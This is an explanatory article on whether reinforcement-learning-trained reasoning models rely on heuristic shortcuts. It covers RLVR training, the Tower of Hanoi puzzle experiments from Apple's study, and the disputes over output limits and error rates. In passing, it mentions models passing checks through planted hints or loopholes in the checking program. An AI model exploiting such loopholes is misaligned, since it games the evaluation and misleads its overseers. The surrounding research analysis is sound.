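# Do Reasoning Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning Still Rely on Heuristic Shortcuts?

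## Reasoning models, and what counts as a shortcut

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's outputs, and each update makes the better-rated outputs more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is usually considered the first reasoning model, and Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon had their own. These models do much better than their predecessors on competition mathematics and programming, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the models have learned general procedures that carry over to problems unlike those in their training. Others think they have learned a large number of patterns that work on familiar problems but fail when someone enlarges a problem or changes a detail.

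The dispute took its present form in October 2024, when Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a test made of controlled variants of the school word problems in GSM8K, a popular benchmark. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Apple, reported that reasoning models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to near-zero accuracy on puzzles past a certain size. Critics replied that output limits and unsolvable puzzles explained some of those failures. By 2026 part of the dispute concerned what happens inside the models. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), for instance, traced how reward training changed the internal activity of small models learning tic-tac-toe.

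### How developers make a reasoning model

Training a reasoning model starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model can already solve some problems, but unreliably. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by giving a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its working inside marked tags before the answer. The reward did not depend on the quality of the working.

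This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024). Earlier methods relied on a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human ratings. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question. The model generates sixteen outputs per question, and the program checks them all. An output's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the sixteen are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct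 outputs and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model keep training stable.

Because the check covers only the final answer, an output that reaches the right number through a crude pattern gets the same reward as one that works through the problem. When all sixteen outputs are wrong, the update has no correct one to favour. The training therefore mostly strengthens what the model can already do occasionally.

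It can strengthen it a great deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its responses grew steadily longer as training went on, with more checking and more changes of approach. (The released DeepSeek-R1 also went through stages of training on example answers, and through a further round of reward training for general helpfulness.)

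A reasoning model's thinking tokens are the tokens it produces as working, and its chain of thought is the written steps between question and answer. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the sequential computation behind any single token, however long the problem is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue from results in complexity theory that writing down intermediate results removes this limit, because the model can read them back and take as many steps as the problem needs. In the idealised case, a model that may write *t* steps can simulate any computation of *t* steps. This is a claim about what such a network could do, and does not guarantee that training finds the right steps.

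Whether reward training seems to add new abilities or make old ones dependable depends partly on how ability is measured. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on one try in twenty has a 5% chance of passing at *k* = 1 and, if the tries are independent, a better than 99% chance at *k* = 100. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions. With one try, the trained versions solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then passed them. On one mathematics benchmark, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128.

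A large *k* also leaves more room for luck, since a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind the rarest correct answers on GSM8K. The base model had solved 25 of these very hard questions at least once, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. The same was true of 23 out of 25 for the trained model. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the base model's results on these questions. The same check on AIME covered only about six questions per model, too few to support a firm conclusion.

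### A shortcut on the Tower of Hanoi

In this debate, a heuristic shortcut is a cue or remembered pattern that gives right answers on familiar cases without the computation that would give right answers in general. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models carry out multi-step inference, uses the word "shortcut" in nearly the same way. In one of its examples, models that had to do arithmetic without written working often treated a series of operations as if the order made no difference. This worked on problems built to a fixed template but failed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

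The Tower of Hanoi is one of the Apple group's puzzles that a reader can check by hand. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of disks of different sizes on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to peg C, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten.

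A simple rule solves every size in the fewest moves. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk moves one peg, always in the same cyclic direction. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The smallest disk cycles from A to C to B if the number of disks is odd, and from A to B to C if it is even.

A solver that knows the three-disk solution might copy its opening for four disks and move the smallest disk to C. After seven legal moves, the three smaller disks are on C, as they should be in the three-disk puzzle, but the fourth disk needs C empty and only B is free. The solver continues by the same rule, moving the largest disk to B and then the others on top of it. After fifteen legal moves, the whole stack is on B, the wrong peg.

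In the Tower of Hanoi, "begin by putting the smallest disk on the goal peg" is a heuristic shortcut in the strict sense. It gives the right first move only when the number of disks is odd, so it would get a perfect score on a test that used only odd numbers of disks.

Using a shortcut differs from recalling a stored answer. A solver that only recites the seven moves for the three-disk Tower of Hanoi has no method, good or bad, for four disks. Nwadike and colleagues define memorization as near-exact reproduction of a sequence the model has seen before, which tolerates only small changes in wording. It becomes a problem for testing when the training data contain test questions or answers, which is called contamination. They also describe a milder form, in which the model has seen thousands of questions of the same type but never this one. After ten thousand school word problems, a model may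 solve the next by completing a pattern, without the thought it might have needed after only three. There is no sharp line between this milder form and shortcut use, and a score for final answers cannot distinguish them.

A careless slip is a different kind of failure, as when a solver knows the odd/even rule but sends the smallest disk the wrong way on move nine. Such slips affect odd and even sizes alike and become more likely as solutions get longer, whereas the copied opening fails on every even size, down to two disks, and never on an odd one. The pattern of errors across sizes can therefore distinguish the two, at least in a toy case. Real failures are harder to classify. On *AlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,000 newly written algorithm problems, reasoning models sometimes built a correct intermediate state and then dropped a valid strategy halfway for a wrong one, which seems worse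 than a slip but is hardly a missing procedure.

A procedure also isn't a shortcut just because the model learned it from examples. A child who learned long division by rote and does it correctly for any two numbers has a general procedure. The odd/even rule would be just as general if a model had learned it from a textbook.

"Shortcut" also has a harmless meaning. In *SenseMath* (2026) it is a valid quick method, such as computing 98 × 50 as 100 × 50 − 100, and a model that misses it does extra work. On problems suited to such methods, the tested models used them in only 20–39% of their ordinary step-by-step answers, but in 68–86% when the prompt encouraged number sense.

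### Three separate claims

"Reasoning models rely on shortcuts" can mean that the models fail outside familiar cases, that their written steps do not produce their answers, or that their internal computation runs on surface cues. People on both sides switch between these meanings, but one can easily be true without the others. The solver that ends on the wrong peg fails outside its familiar case, even though its written moves are what put the stack there. Another model might solve every problem by a sound internal method while its written steps play no part in producing its answers. A model that depends on a surface cue will show no failure as long as the cue stays in the test.

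Failure outside familiar cases is behavioural, so testing for it requires a controlled comparison, in which researchers change one feature of a problem but keep the required method the same. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models correctly answered 84.9% of genuine riddles but only 50.7% of questions phrased as riddles that had plain, literal answers. The riddle format seems to have led models to interpret literal questions inventively. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal reading on the large majority of those questions. Part of the gap may be due to recall, though, because some of the genuine riddles were probably in the training data, which would raise the score on them. Comparisons like this have to rule out the effects of anything else that changes along with the chosen feature. For example, a bigger puzzle needs a longer answer, and a reworded problem can become ambiguous or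 impossible.

Removing a cue gives better evidence of whether it caused the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts an answer as shortcut reasoning if it passes while a planted hint or a loophole in the checking program is present, but fails once the experimenters remove it. This test gives clear results for planted cues, but it can't be used for something like the copied opening, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

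Researchers have to interfere with written steps to find out whether the steps produce the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly with at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the final answer changes, the step was load-bearing. If the model still reaches the right answer, the text at that point did not determine it. Jia and Mu note that this tests whether the text constrains the answer, and leaves open whether the text describes what the network computed. Reaching the right answer after a damaged step also doesn't count against the model's competence, since a mathematician can do the same by reading past a misprint.

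Claims about internal computation need evidence from activations, the numbers that pass through a network's layers as it runs. Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from those numbers. A probe can succeed even when the model's behaviour does not depend on that property. Nagar and Tan found that probes could distinguish impossible tic-tac-toe boards from possible ones perfectly at every layer, but the models still proposed ordinary moves on the impossible boards.

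A change to the activations that changes the output would show dependence. The standard method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run or model into another. *Reason to Rote* (2025) used versions of a model from before and after it memorised wrong answers in its training data. Copying the activations of selected neurons from the earlier version into the later one largely removed the memorised answers and restored accuracy on held-out problems to 100%. Few results about full-sized reasoning models are as clear, because researchers seldom have a matching "before" version or know in advance which answers are memorised.

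### Two views of what reasoning requires

More evidence would not settle all of the disagreement, because some of it is about what the word "reasoning" means. For Shojaee and colleagues, reasoning requires a procedure that generalises. They ask whether models are "capable of generalizable reasoning" or rely on pattern matching, and their puzzles test whether a method that works at one size also works at the next. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more exactly, as a search in which each intermediate result determines what to do next and when to stop. A solver that recites seven stored moves for the three-disk Tower of Hanoi gets the right answer but does not meet this definition, because its intermediate results do not affect what it does.

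Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, treat reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information, and hold that it can be purely behavioural. On their account, a model that imitates a person thinking aloud, tries out what it has produced and corrects itself is reasoning, even if it understands nothing. They concede that such reasoning is brittle, but add that people often rely on rules of thumb they could not justify, and that it is odd to demand flawless performance from models on problems most people would get wrong.

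Kempt and Lavie are arguing with stricter authors. Felin and Holweg (2024) hold that reasoning needs causal expectations about the world, which a system that only relates inputs to outputs cannot form. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that rebuilding human-like cognition this way would take impossible amounts of computation. Kempt and Lavie answer that models which correct their own mistakes have shown more capacity than one would expect from these arguments. Their answer has some force against Felin and Holweg but little against the proof, which concerns human-like cognition as a whole and is compatible with success on many particular tasks.

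In practice, the two views differ on what a failure proves. For anyone who requires a general procedure, fifteen legal moves to the wrong peg are enough to show that the solver lacked one. Kempt and Lavie see them as the kind of mistake people also make. But Kempt and Lavie also assume that models gain information from their own written output, which is true only where the written steps contribute to the answer. In Jia and Mu's tests on GSM8K, the easiest of their three benchmarks, the model they studied most closely nearly always reached the right answer, whatever change they made to a written step.

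## The collapse on scaled-up puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues tested the behavioural claim that reasoning models fail outside familiar cases. They chose puzzles with short, fixed rules, made them larger step by step, and had a program check every move. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the numbers below apply to that generation.

### Why the authors left mathematics benchmarks

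Reasoning models had already made large gains in mathematics when the study began. Shojaee and colleagues saw three possible sources: more exposure to benchmark problems during training, the extra computation from thinking tokens, or better reasoning learned from rewards. They first compared reasoning models with ordinary ones under the same token budget, scoring both by pass@k. Ordinary models use fewer tokens per attempt, so they could make more attempts.

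On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, reasoning and non-reasoning models performed about equally well. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME problems, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems. Harder problems may bring out a real advantage, or the pattern may be due to contamination. The 2025 problems were newer and less likely to be in the training data, so a model that relied on remembered answers would lose more on them.

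Shojaee and colleagues lean towards contamination as the explanation, because human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 while the models scored lower. This is fairly weak evidence, since problems that suit students may not suit models. But it was enough to show that a benchmark score reflects both how hard a problem is and how likely the model is to have seen it.

Puzzles of adjustable size let experimenters lengthen a problem without changing its rules. The authors also hoped that puzzles would avoid the contamination of established benchmarks. The Tower of Hanoi only partly avoids it, because code that solves the puzzle is freely available online. But a model is unlikely to have seen the full list of 1,023 moves for ten disks, or a much longer list.

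### Four puzzles and a simulator

Besides the Tower of Hanoi, with its 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves for *N* disks, the authors used three other puzzles.

Checker Jumping is played on a row of squares, with *N* red checkers on the left, *N* blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it can't move backward. The aim is to swap the two colours. The shortest solution takes (*N* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves, which is 3 for one checker per side, 15 for three and 120 for ten.

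In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, on either bank or in the boat. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for more. Two pairs can cross in 5 trips, and three pairs need 11. (Critics later pointed out that some of the larger versions have no solution.)

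Blocks World starts with two stacks of lettered blocks and an empty space. The player may move only the top block of a stack and must take both stacks apart to build a single one that alternates between their blocks. The number of moves grows roughly linearly with *N* in River Crossing and Blocks World, but doubles with each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi.

A simulator for each puzzle ran the model's answer one move at a time. For the Tower of Hanoi, it checked that the pegs existed, that the starting peg had a disk on it, that the named disk was on top, and that the disk would not land on a smaller one. Answers with more moves than necessary still passed. A single illegal move made the answer wrong, and the simulator recorded where it occurred.

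The main comparisons paired a model that wrote extended working with a counterpart that did not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. The paper also reports the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose working OpenAI does not show, and of a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Every model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

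A model that succeeds 11% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all 25 attempts, so a score of zero does not prove that a model can never solve the puzzle. It does show that the model is far less reliable than one would expect of a solver that had mastered the method.

The prompts required the models to give the full list of moves as their answer, and to write out the full list for every candidate solution they considered while working. This takes a great deal of text at large puzzle sizes. The prompts also included a small solved example to show the format, which for the Tower of Hanoi was the seven-move solution for three disks.

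### Three regimes

Shojaee and colleagues report that on the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On middle-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and allowing more attempts did not help.

The results on middle-sized puzzles are good evidence for reasoning models, though people who cite the paper for its title tend to overlook them. Yue and colleagues had found that base models caught up with their reward-trained versions on mathematics when given enough tries. On these puzzles, the ordinary models did not catch up when given the same number of tokens. The two results don't strictly conflict, since Yue and colleagues allowed up to hundreds of tries and used different models. But the puzzles do show that the extra working helped more than repeated guessing with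 the same number of tokens.

On the largest puzzles, accuracy fell to near zero, which the authors call a collapse. The size at which this happened differed from model to model. The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, then began to use fewer near the point of collapse. The drop in tokens was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shojaee and colleagues consider this drop one of their most important results. They interpret it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far the models' reasoning scales, because the models were mostly well below their length limits and had room for more working. The token counts alone don't show such a limit, since a model might also shorten its working because the complete answer would be too long to write. That possibility is part of the dispute over output limits.

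### Attempts inside the working

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows its working, so the authors could look there for solutions it generated before its final answer. They used a program to extract each list of moves, remove exact repeats, and run the rest through the simulator. They then plotted the correct and incorrect attempts by their position in the working.

On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On puzzles of moderate size, it tried wrong solutions first and found correct ones mostly towards the end. On large puzzles, it found no correct solutions and often stayed with an early wrong answer until the end.

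On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to three disks (four in the published version), the accuracy of the attempted solutions tended to fall as the reasoning went on. On mid-sized puzzles, with up to seven disks, it rose slightly, and with eight or more disks it stayed near zero throughout.

At large sizes, no correct list of moves appeared in the models' working, so they did not find the right solution and then copy it out badly. But a list counts as correct only if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal. A model that followed the right method but made one mistake in 255 moves would also leave no correct list, so the plots can't be used to distinguish that from a wrong method.

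The transcripts in the appendix show more clearly what goes wrong. In one, on a two-disk Tower of Hanoi, the model found the three-move solution immediately, then went over it six more times, partly because it thought the goal might contain a typo. In another, on River Crossing with two pairs, the model twice flagged a rule violation even though the actor's own agent was present. It then missed a real violation on the third crossing and gave a wrong answer. The study's standard prompt for this puzzle includes a correct solution for two pairs as its format example, so a solver that copied the example would have passed. At least in this case, the model failed at checking the rules, and it did so on a very small puzzle.

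### Where the first error comes

An answer that fails on its second move lowers accuracy as much as one that fails on its last, so Shojaee and colleagues also looked at the position of the first wrong move.

"The Illusion of Thinking" reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking often made its first error on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi only around move 100. Models sometimes failed within 50 moves with fifteen disks but made more than 100 correct moves with eight. The paper argues that a solver with a consistent method would fail at a more consistent point.

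The structure of the puzzle strengthens this argument. The shortest solution for fifteen disks starts by moving the top eight out of the way, and these first 255 moves are the eight-disk solution with the goal peg and the spare peg swapped. So at fifteen disks the models failed on a stretch that required almost the same moves they had made correctly at eight. The overall size of the puzzle seems to have affected how well the models made moves that hardly depend on it.

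The pattern may still be partly chance. If a solver is equally likely to slip on every move, the position of its first error varies widely between attempts, so one run could end at move 40 and another at move 150. A difference between averages over 25 attempts would mean more than a difference between single runs. The paper's statement that models "sometimes" behave this way also leaves it unclear how regular the pattern was. At the largest sizes, the paper reports, the ordinary models occasionally lasted longer than the reasoning models. On average, across all four puzzles, the reasoning models made their first error later, but with more variation.

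The long error-free openings don't settle whether the model has a method, either. A hundred correct moves is far more than the seven in the prompt and too many to guess, but they could come from memory. By the same nesting, the first 127 moves for ten disks are the seven-disk solution with the spare peg as its target. A solver that had memorised the seven-disk solution and could swap two pegs would get past move 100 at ten disks without a general rule.

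The contrast between puzzles is larger. Claude was close to perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, rarely getting past about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that written solutions to River Crossing with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models may never have memorised them. This is probably the study's most direct evidence of learned patterns, but it is still a guess about training data that the researchers could not inspect. The puzzles also differ in how they are solved. A simple rule gives each next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing takes some searching, and even a short solution can be hard to find.

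### The argument in premises

The critics' case combines these results with an assumption about what a proper solver would do. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. As the puzzles grow, the models' accuracy falls to near zero.
2. No outside limit, such as a cap on output length or a fault in the test, explains the fall.
3. A solver with a general procedure for the puzzle would not collapse in this way.
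4. So the models have no general procedure, and they rely on patterns that match familiar cases.

Shojaee and colleagues argue for the first two and assume something close to the third. They conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". The firmer statements about pattern matching come mostly from people who cited them.

Hardly anyone disputes that accuracy collapsed for the models tested. Even Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), researchers at Pfizer, accept the "reasoning cliff" as a compelling finding in their critical reply, *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. Some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable, so scores of zero on them aren't evidence of failure, but this doesn't affect the results on the other three puzzles.

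Most of the early replies disputed the second premise. Khan and colleagues argue that artifacts of the experiment confound the conclusion. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* makes the same case in more detail, arguing that the Tower of Hanoi answers exceeded the models' output limits at the sizes where accuracy collapsed, and that the models acknowledged this in their responses. If that is right, the collapse reflects a limit on how much a model can write. Shojaee and colleagues disagree, and their reply is best discussed alongside the calculation of output limits.

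Even if nothing outside the model caused the collapse, an objector can still reject the third premise. People who know the rule for the Tower of Hanoi make mistakes on long runs of it. A solver that slips once in a few hundred moves will almost never complete a thousand correctly, so it can collapse despite having a general procedure. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm into the prompt, accuracy did not improve. This may strengthen the case against the models, since they could not even follow instructions. But it also suggests that the difficulty lies in carrying out a long procedure, in which case the collapse is weak evidence about whether the models knew one.

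Even if all three premises are true and the models have no fully general procedure, it doesn't follow that they match stored patterns. They might have a procedure that works up to a certain length, or apply the right rule but lose track of where the disks are. The copied opening described earlier would be the kind of pattern the conclusion needs, but it can't explain these failures. It leads only to legal moves and fails only at even sizes, whereas the models made illegal moves partway through and failed at both odd and even sizes from eight disks up. If the models did rely on learned patterns, those patterns were subtler, and accuracy by size does not identify them.

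### Marcus and Kambhampati

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the scientist and author Gary Marcus was the most prominent person to draw the stronger conclusion. He argues that neural networks generalise well within their training distribution, the range of examples they learn from, but tend to break down outside it. He first made this case in 1998 with simple networks that failed on elementary mathematics and sentence prediction, and he reads the Apple results as the same failure in much larger systems.

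His essay focuses on the Tower of Hanoi. He notes that Claude scored below 80% on seven disks and almost never solved eight, and that o3-mini did no better, although first-year students write programs that solve the puzzle at any size. He warns that a model that does well on a small test, such as four disks, can seem to have a general solution when it has none. This fairly describes what the study found, but the study does not test the separate claim that such systems are no route to general intelligence.

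Marcus concedes one weakness in the paper, since many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He gives two answers. The first is that people invented computers to get past such limits, so an artificial general intelligence ought to combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. The second is that people usually fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it. The first answer shifts the question from how the models work to what we should want from them. The second is relevant but weaker than it seems, because success depends on how accurately a model can track the puzzle's state in its own text while it writes, and having plenty of storage does not guarantee that.

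Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the study, wrote to Marcus that he and his colleagues were struck that the models did no better when given the algorithm and that their written reasoning did not look logical. He said the team was not arguing that people have no limits.

Marcus shares the credit with Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning. Kambhampati had tested language models on planning problems for several years, and in 2024 he, Karthik Valmeekam and Kaya Stechly published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on their benchmark, PlanBench. Marcus describes Kambhampati as perhaps the first person to show that a reasoning model had the kind of problem that the Apple group later documented. Shojaee and colleagues instead cite Valmeekam's work on o1 as evidence that reasoning models had improved significantly on earlier models at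 puzzles. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model can do much better than its predecessors at small planning problems and still fail at larger ones. The Apple results show the same pattern across the middle and upper ranges of puzzle complexity.

Kambhampati's own position is milder than Marcus's use of it suggests. He told Marcus that failing to learn any single underlying algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer" for using these models. He thinks reward training teaches them to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches of text. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he calls what the models do "approximate retrieval", which is somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He calls the length of procedure that training has prepared a model to follow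 its "inference horizon", and he thinks the Apple study exposed it.

The horizon fits the data better than a plain lack of ability does. It is consistent with reasoning models doing well in the middle range and with different models collapsing at different points. But it does not explain why the first error sometimes came earlier at fifteen disks than at eight. If the horizon is simply a number of steps, a model that can follow a procedure for 100 moves at eight disks should manage about as many at fifteen.

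### The revised paper and later models

In the June 2025 paper, Shojaee and colleagues claimed that the models' accuracy collapses completely, that there is a limit on how their reasoning effort scales, and that they cannot make use of an explicit algorithm. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, has the same title and still reports the three regimes and the collapse. It adds an appendix that responds to the main criticisms, and a third pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, to the comparison with and without thinking.

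They also softened some of the wording slightly. They now write that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models "slightly widens" on AIME 2024, where an earlier version said only that it widened, and that the AIME scores point to "some degree" of contamination. The abstract and introduction still describe a fundamental scaling limitation, and they don't restrict it to puzzles with long answers.

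Newer models may collapse only on larger puzzles, or not at all. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong", that they came from a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The Quanta essay reports no new run of the puzzles, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati agrees that newer models can handle larger problems, though unevenly, but thinks that most of the time they are probably still not learning the algorithm.

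Running newer models on larger puzzles could test the disagreement between Kambhampati and Bubeck. If Kambhampati is right, the models should solve the ten-disk puzzle but collapse at some larger size, with the first error again coming at inconsistent points. If Bubeck is right, they should not collapse at any size within their output limits. Either result would be hard to interpret without knowing how much of the original collapse came from output limits.

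## Output limits and accumulated slips on the Tower of Hanoi

With enough disks, the list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi becomes too long for a model to write in one response. The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested began to fail at seven or eight disks and had mostly collapsed by nine. The output limit explains this collapse if the answers no longer fit at those sizes. Otherwise, the collapse has another cause, possibly the accumulation of rare mistakes.

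### How many disks fit

The best-known argument about length comes from a June 2025 comment on the Apple paper, which first appeared as *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025). "C. Opus" is Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the model write most of the text and did not expect anyone to take it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire", and the technology news site The Decoder reported that he described it as a joke full of errors. Many people still shared it as a serious rebuttal, and researchers later tested its claims.

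The first version of Opus and Lawsen's paper wrongly assumed that the test required a model to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. The prompt asked for a complete list only with each candidate solution. At five tokens a move, their assumption meant that a puzzle with *N* disks would take about 5 × (2<sup>N</sup> − 1)<sup>2</sup> tokens. They concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 64,000 tokens each, could manage seven or eight disks at most, which matched the observed collapse almost exactly. But the formula doesn't give those limits. Seven disks would take 5 × 127<sup>2</sup>, or about 80,600 tokens, so the models should have been unable to solve more than six, but they often solved seven.

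In the corrected version, Lawsen assumes about ten tokens per move and a single list of moves, which gives 10 × (2<sup>N</sup> − 1) tokens for N disks. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen take 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens is therefore enough for twelve disks but not thirteen, while o3-mini, with 100,000 tokens, could reach thirteen.

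A model also needs tokens for its reasoning. If it wrote the full list of moves once while thinking and again as its answer, the largest puzzle it could finish would have eleven disks. At eight disks, though, a single list takes only about 2,550 tokens, so a model could write it 25 times within its budget. At nine disks it could do so twelve times. The cap would therefore cause failures at these sizes only if the model redrafted the list a very large number of times.

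Lawsen accepts in the corrected version that the reported collapse comes before the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar reply, and their published paper drops all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. The limit could explain the failures at thirteen disks and above in their original results, but the critics' argument never depended on those failures.

### Whether the models chose to stop

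With the hard limit gone, Lawsen's argument is that the models chose to stop early. His evidence is a post by a Twitter user who reran the puzzle and found a model writing that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Opus and Lawsen infer that the models understood the solution but declined to write it all out, and that an automatic grader cannot tell this apart from failure.

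Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, made a more careful case in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, after reproducing some of the Apple results. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the drop in thinking tokens on the hardest puzzles as a fundamental limit. In the passage that The Decoder quotes, Chan says he thinks the models recognise that they are likely to make mistakes in thousands of steps and look for another approach, which he calls "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models".

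This is a reasonable explanation of the falling token counts, at least on the largest puzzles. It works less well at eight disks, where the full list would take about 4% of the budget and stopping early would save little. A model that stops voluntarily should also leave a list that is correct up to that point, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move at eight disks typically came within the first fifth of the solution.

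Their evidence is not quite conclusive. The simulator recorded what kind of failure ended each attempt, but the authors analyzed where failures occurred, so it is unclear how many of the "first errors" were lists that ended early. They also discarded answers that did not follow the requested format, which may have removed some of the ones that trailed off. The single quoted output shows that stopping happens, but not how often. A count of illegal moves and voluntary stops for each model and puzzle size would largely settle the question.

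### A constant rate of slips

Opus and Lawsen mention accumulated mistakes mainly to reject the idea that they are a fundamental limit on language models. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the mistakes are independent, it gets *T* tokens right with probability *p*<sup>T</sup>. For 10,000 tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is about 37% if accuracy per token is 99.99%, and less than 0.005% if it is 99.9%. Opus and Lawsen object that treating this as a fundamental limit assumes that models can't notice and adapt to their own limitations.

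But the formula helps their case more than they acknowledge, because it shows how quickly a solver's accuracy could collapse even if it had the right method. The published Apple paper gives one exact score to apply the formula to, DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves.

Suppose that R1 knew the procedure and carried out each move correctly with the same probability *p*. Then *p*<sup>255</sup> = 0.182 for eight disks, which gives *p* ≈ 0.993, or one slip in about 150 moves. The predicted success rate is about 43% with seven disks (127 moves) and about 3% with nine (511 moves). Each extra disk a little more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A solver can therefore go from failing about half the time to failing almost always when two disks are added, with no change in its method, so the steep drop alone does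 not show that R1 lacks the procedure.

The 18.2% score is uncertain. It cannot come from the reported 25 attempts, since four successes would be 16% and five would be 20%. It could be four out of 22 if three badly formatted answers were discarded. But another score from the same test, 44.1% on a small Blocks World puzzle, is impossible with 25 or fewer attempts, so the number of runs is unclear. If the score was four out of 22, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%, which would put the prediction between 23% and 64% for seven disks and between about 0.3% and 16% for nine. Shojaee and colleagues report that models scored above 50% on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of around a hundred moves, which is consistent with the seven-disk range but does little to narrow it.

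### Errors that come too early

The positions of the first errors are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues say the first error with eight disks typically comes around move 40, but elsewhere in the same appendix they say around move 50. They do not tie either number to one model, so the numbers can be compared with what they say about the reasoning models as a group, but not directly with R1's 18.2%.

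A solver that averages one slip every 45 moves would solve seven disks about 6% of the time and six disks about 24% of the time. The models did far better, scoring above 50% at around a hundred moves. Taken at face value, these results mean the models made more mistakes per move on the eight-disk puzzle than on smaller ones.

The scores that Marcus quoted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, below 80% on seven disks and almost zero on eight, also suggest that a constant rate of slips alone doesn't explain the drop. If Claude scored even 50% on seven disks, a constant rate would predict about 25% on eight, and one success or none in 25 attempts would then be very unlikely (under 1%).

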